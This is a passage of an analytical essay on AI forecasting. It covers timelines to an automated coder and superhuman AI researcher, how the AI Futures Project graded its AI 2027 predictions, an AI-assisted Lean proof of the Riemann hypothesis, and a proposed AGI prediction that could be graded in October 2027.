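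The nearest milestone is an automated coder, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the latest median forecasts for its arrival: November 2027 from Kokotajlo, January 2029 from Halstead and January 2030 from Lifland. These forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

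The authors' favorite method starts from uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Uplift minus one is the part that AI adds, and they assume that this part doubles at regular intervals:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months, U₀ is today's uplift, and U₁ is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo estimates that D is 5, U₀ is 2 and U₁ is 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. His overall median is earlier because it also draws on other methods.

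The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and one of 4 to September 2027.

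Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) became much more confident of rapid progress in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would prefer a staff of AI researchers to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

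METR's investigation of Anthropic was the main reason. The group calculated that it implied AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. But METR's estimate had a wide range and covered only one company. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

### Comparing dates for different events

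| Forecast | Event | When | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
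| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The November 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different capabilities, so the gap of more than 22 years between them doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree. For example, a system could replace all of an AI company's programmers and still be useless at negotiating contracts. FutureSearch put several forecasters on one chart and admitted that its shared definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

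The last row allows a fairer comparison. The AI Futures Project describes these systems as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard of ability than the panel's 90th percentile. Yet the group sees up to a 65% chance of them before 2028, while the panel's experts don't reach 25% for their lower standard until 2039. The two forecasts really do disagree, because the group expects a harder event sooner. Differences in cost, commercial availability and survey dates could explain only a little of the gap.

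Neither forecast supports a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. The panel would consider it very unlikely, and the AI Futures Project gives the strictest version of the prediction about a 50% chance if nobody deliberately slows down.

Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He is a cognitive scientist who has long disputed that bigger language models will become generally intelligent. His reasons included that models were unreliable and that scaling them brought diminishing returns. He wrote before the results of 2026, which have weakened his argument about diminishing returns more than his argument about reliability.

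### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the project's measurable predictions by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, rather than just marking each one a hit or a miss. If the scenario had a model reaching some score after six months and it actually took ten, progress was at 60% of the predicted pace.

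Overall, measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of that pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

The group got 65% by averaging its results by category. It explained that it did this because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a more flattering 75%.

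At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI's takeover of research would begin in late 2027 and end in the middle of 2029. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November they estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, though this is only one measure and others may still be behind.

This kind of grading would suit Benaich's record, since his most common mistake is bad timing. A prediction that comes true after fifteen months would get a pace of 80% instead of the same grade as one that never comes true. But the prediction has to be about something measurable, so this grading wouldn't work for "AGI 2027".

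### The Riemann hypothesis and what remains uneven

The strongest recent evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's models. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

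Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at a dinner the night before whether AI would need several more years to prove it, and that he advised against being sure of such things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had still put the proof in 2035.

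The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which a foundation offers $1 million each. A year before the proof, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. A proof in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but anyone who saw a 40% chance that this wouldn't happen by 2040 can't have thought it very likely in 2026.

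Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%. The actual score was 81%. Some forecasters had expected fast progress because so many labs were training their models to do well on that test.

How much the Riemann proof reveals about AGI depends on whether the ability behind it carries over to other work. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That is plausible, because a model can attempt a proof thousands of times and a computer can reject every failure. Some AI research can be tested the same way, for example by measuring whether a change makes training faster.

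In most occupations, work can't be checked as quickly or clearly as a proof in Lean. A lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract clause was a good idea, and nobody can rerun the negotiation a thousand times. Teachers and managers get late, ambiguous feedback. AI may still progress quickly in these jobs, but its success at proving theorems in Lean is weak evidence that it will.

People also played an important part in the November results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days that included the Riemann proof and proofs of a major result in complexity theory. According to the article, human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. An AI system that also did this work would be much closer to beating human-led research.

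AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make readers trust the panel's late dates less. But the proof is in AI's strongest field, so it doesn't make AGI likely within ten months by the panel's definition, which depends on the occupation where AI is weakest. FutureSearch's definition looks much more attainable by October 2027, since it only requires AI to be able to do most cognitive labor.

### A prediction that could be graded in October 2027

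The most direct test would have AI systems and professionals do the same work. Suppose evaluators chose 20 occupations and 50 tasks from each. To estimate the 90th percentile of human performance, they would need at least ten professionals per task. If each task took four hours at $75 an hour, the human work would cost $3 million, not including grading. A lab could easily afford this, but nobody is required to run the test before October, and it would leave out most occupations.

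A vote by the institute's panel is more practical. The institute runs surveys every month and has already tied its own AGI question to agreement among the panelists. The panelists could consider tests, prices and experience from many industries, and none of them would be grading their own prediction. Their opinion might lag behind a system's ability by some months, but they would find it hard to overlook a system that beat excellent professionals in every office job.

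Benaich would have to ask the institute to include the question in September 2027. He has promised not to change the published wording, so he should add the new version as a dated note and commit to grading by it. Otherwise, it might be no more binding than the essay on Chinese models turned out to be. Support from between a quarter and half of the panel could count as a partial. The full prediction would be:

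> By 30 September 2027, more than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's responding panelists agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.
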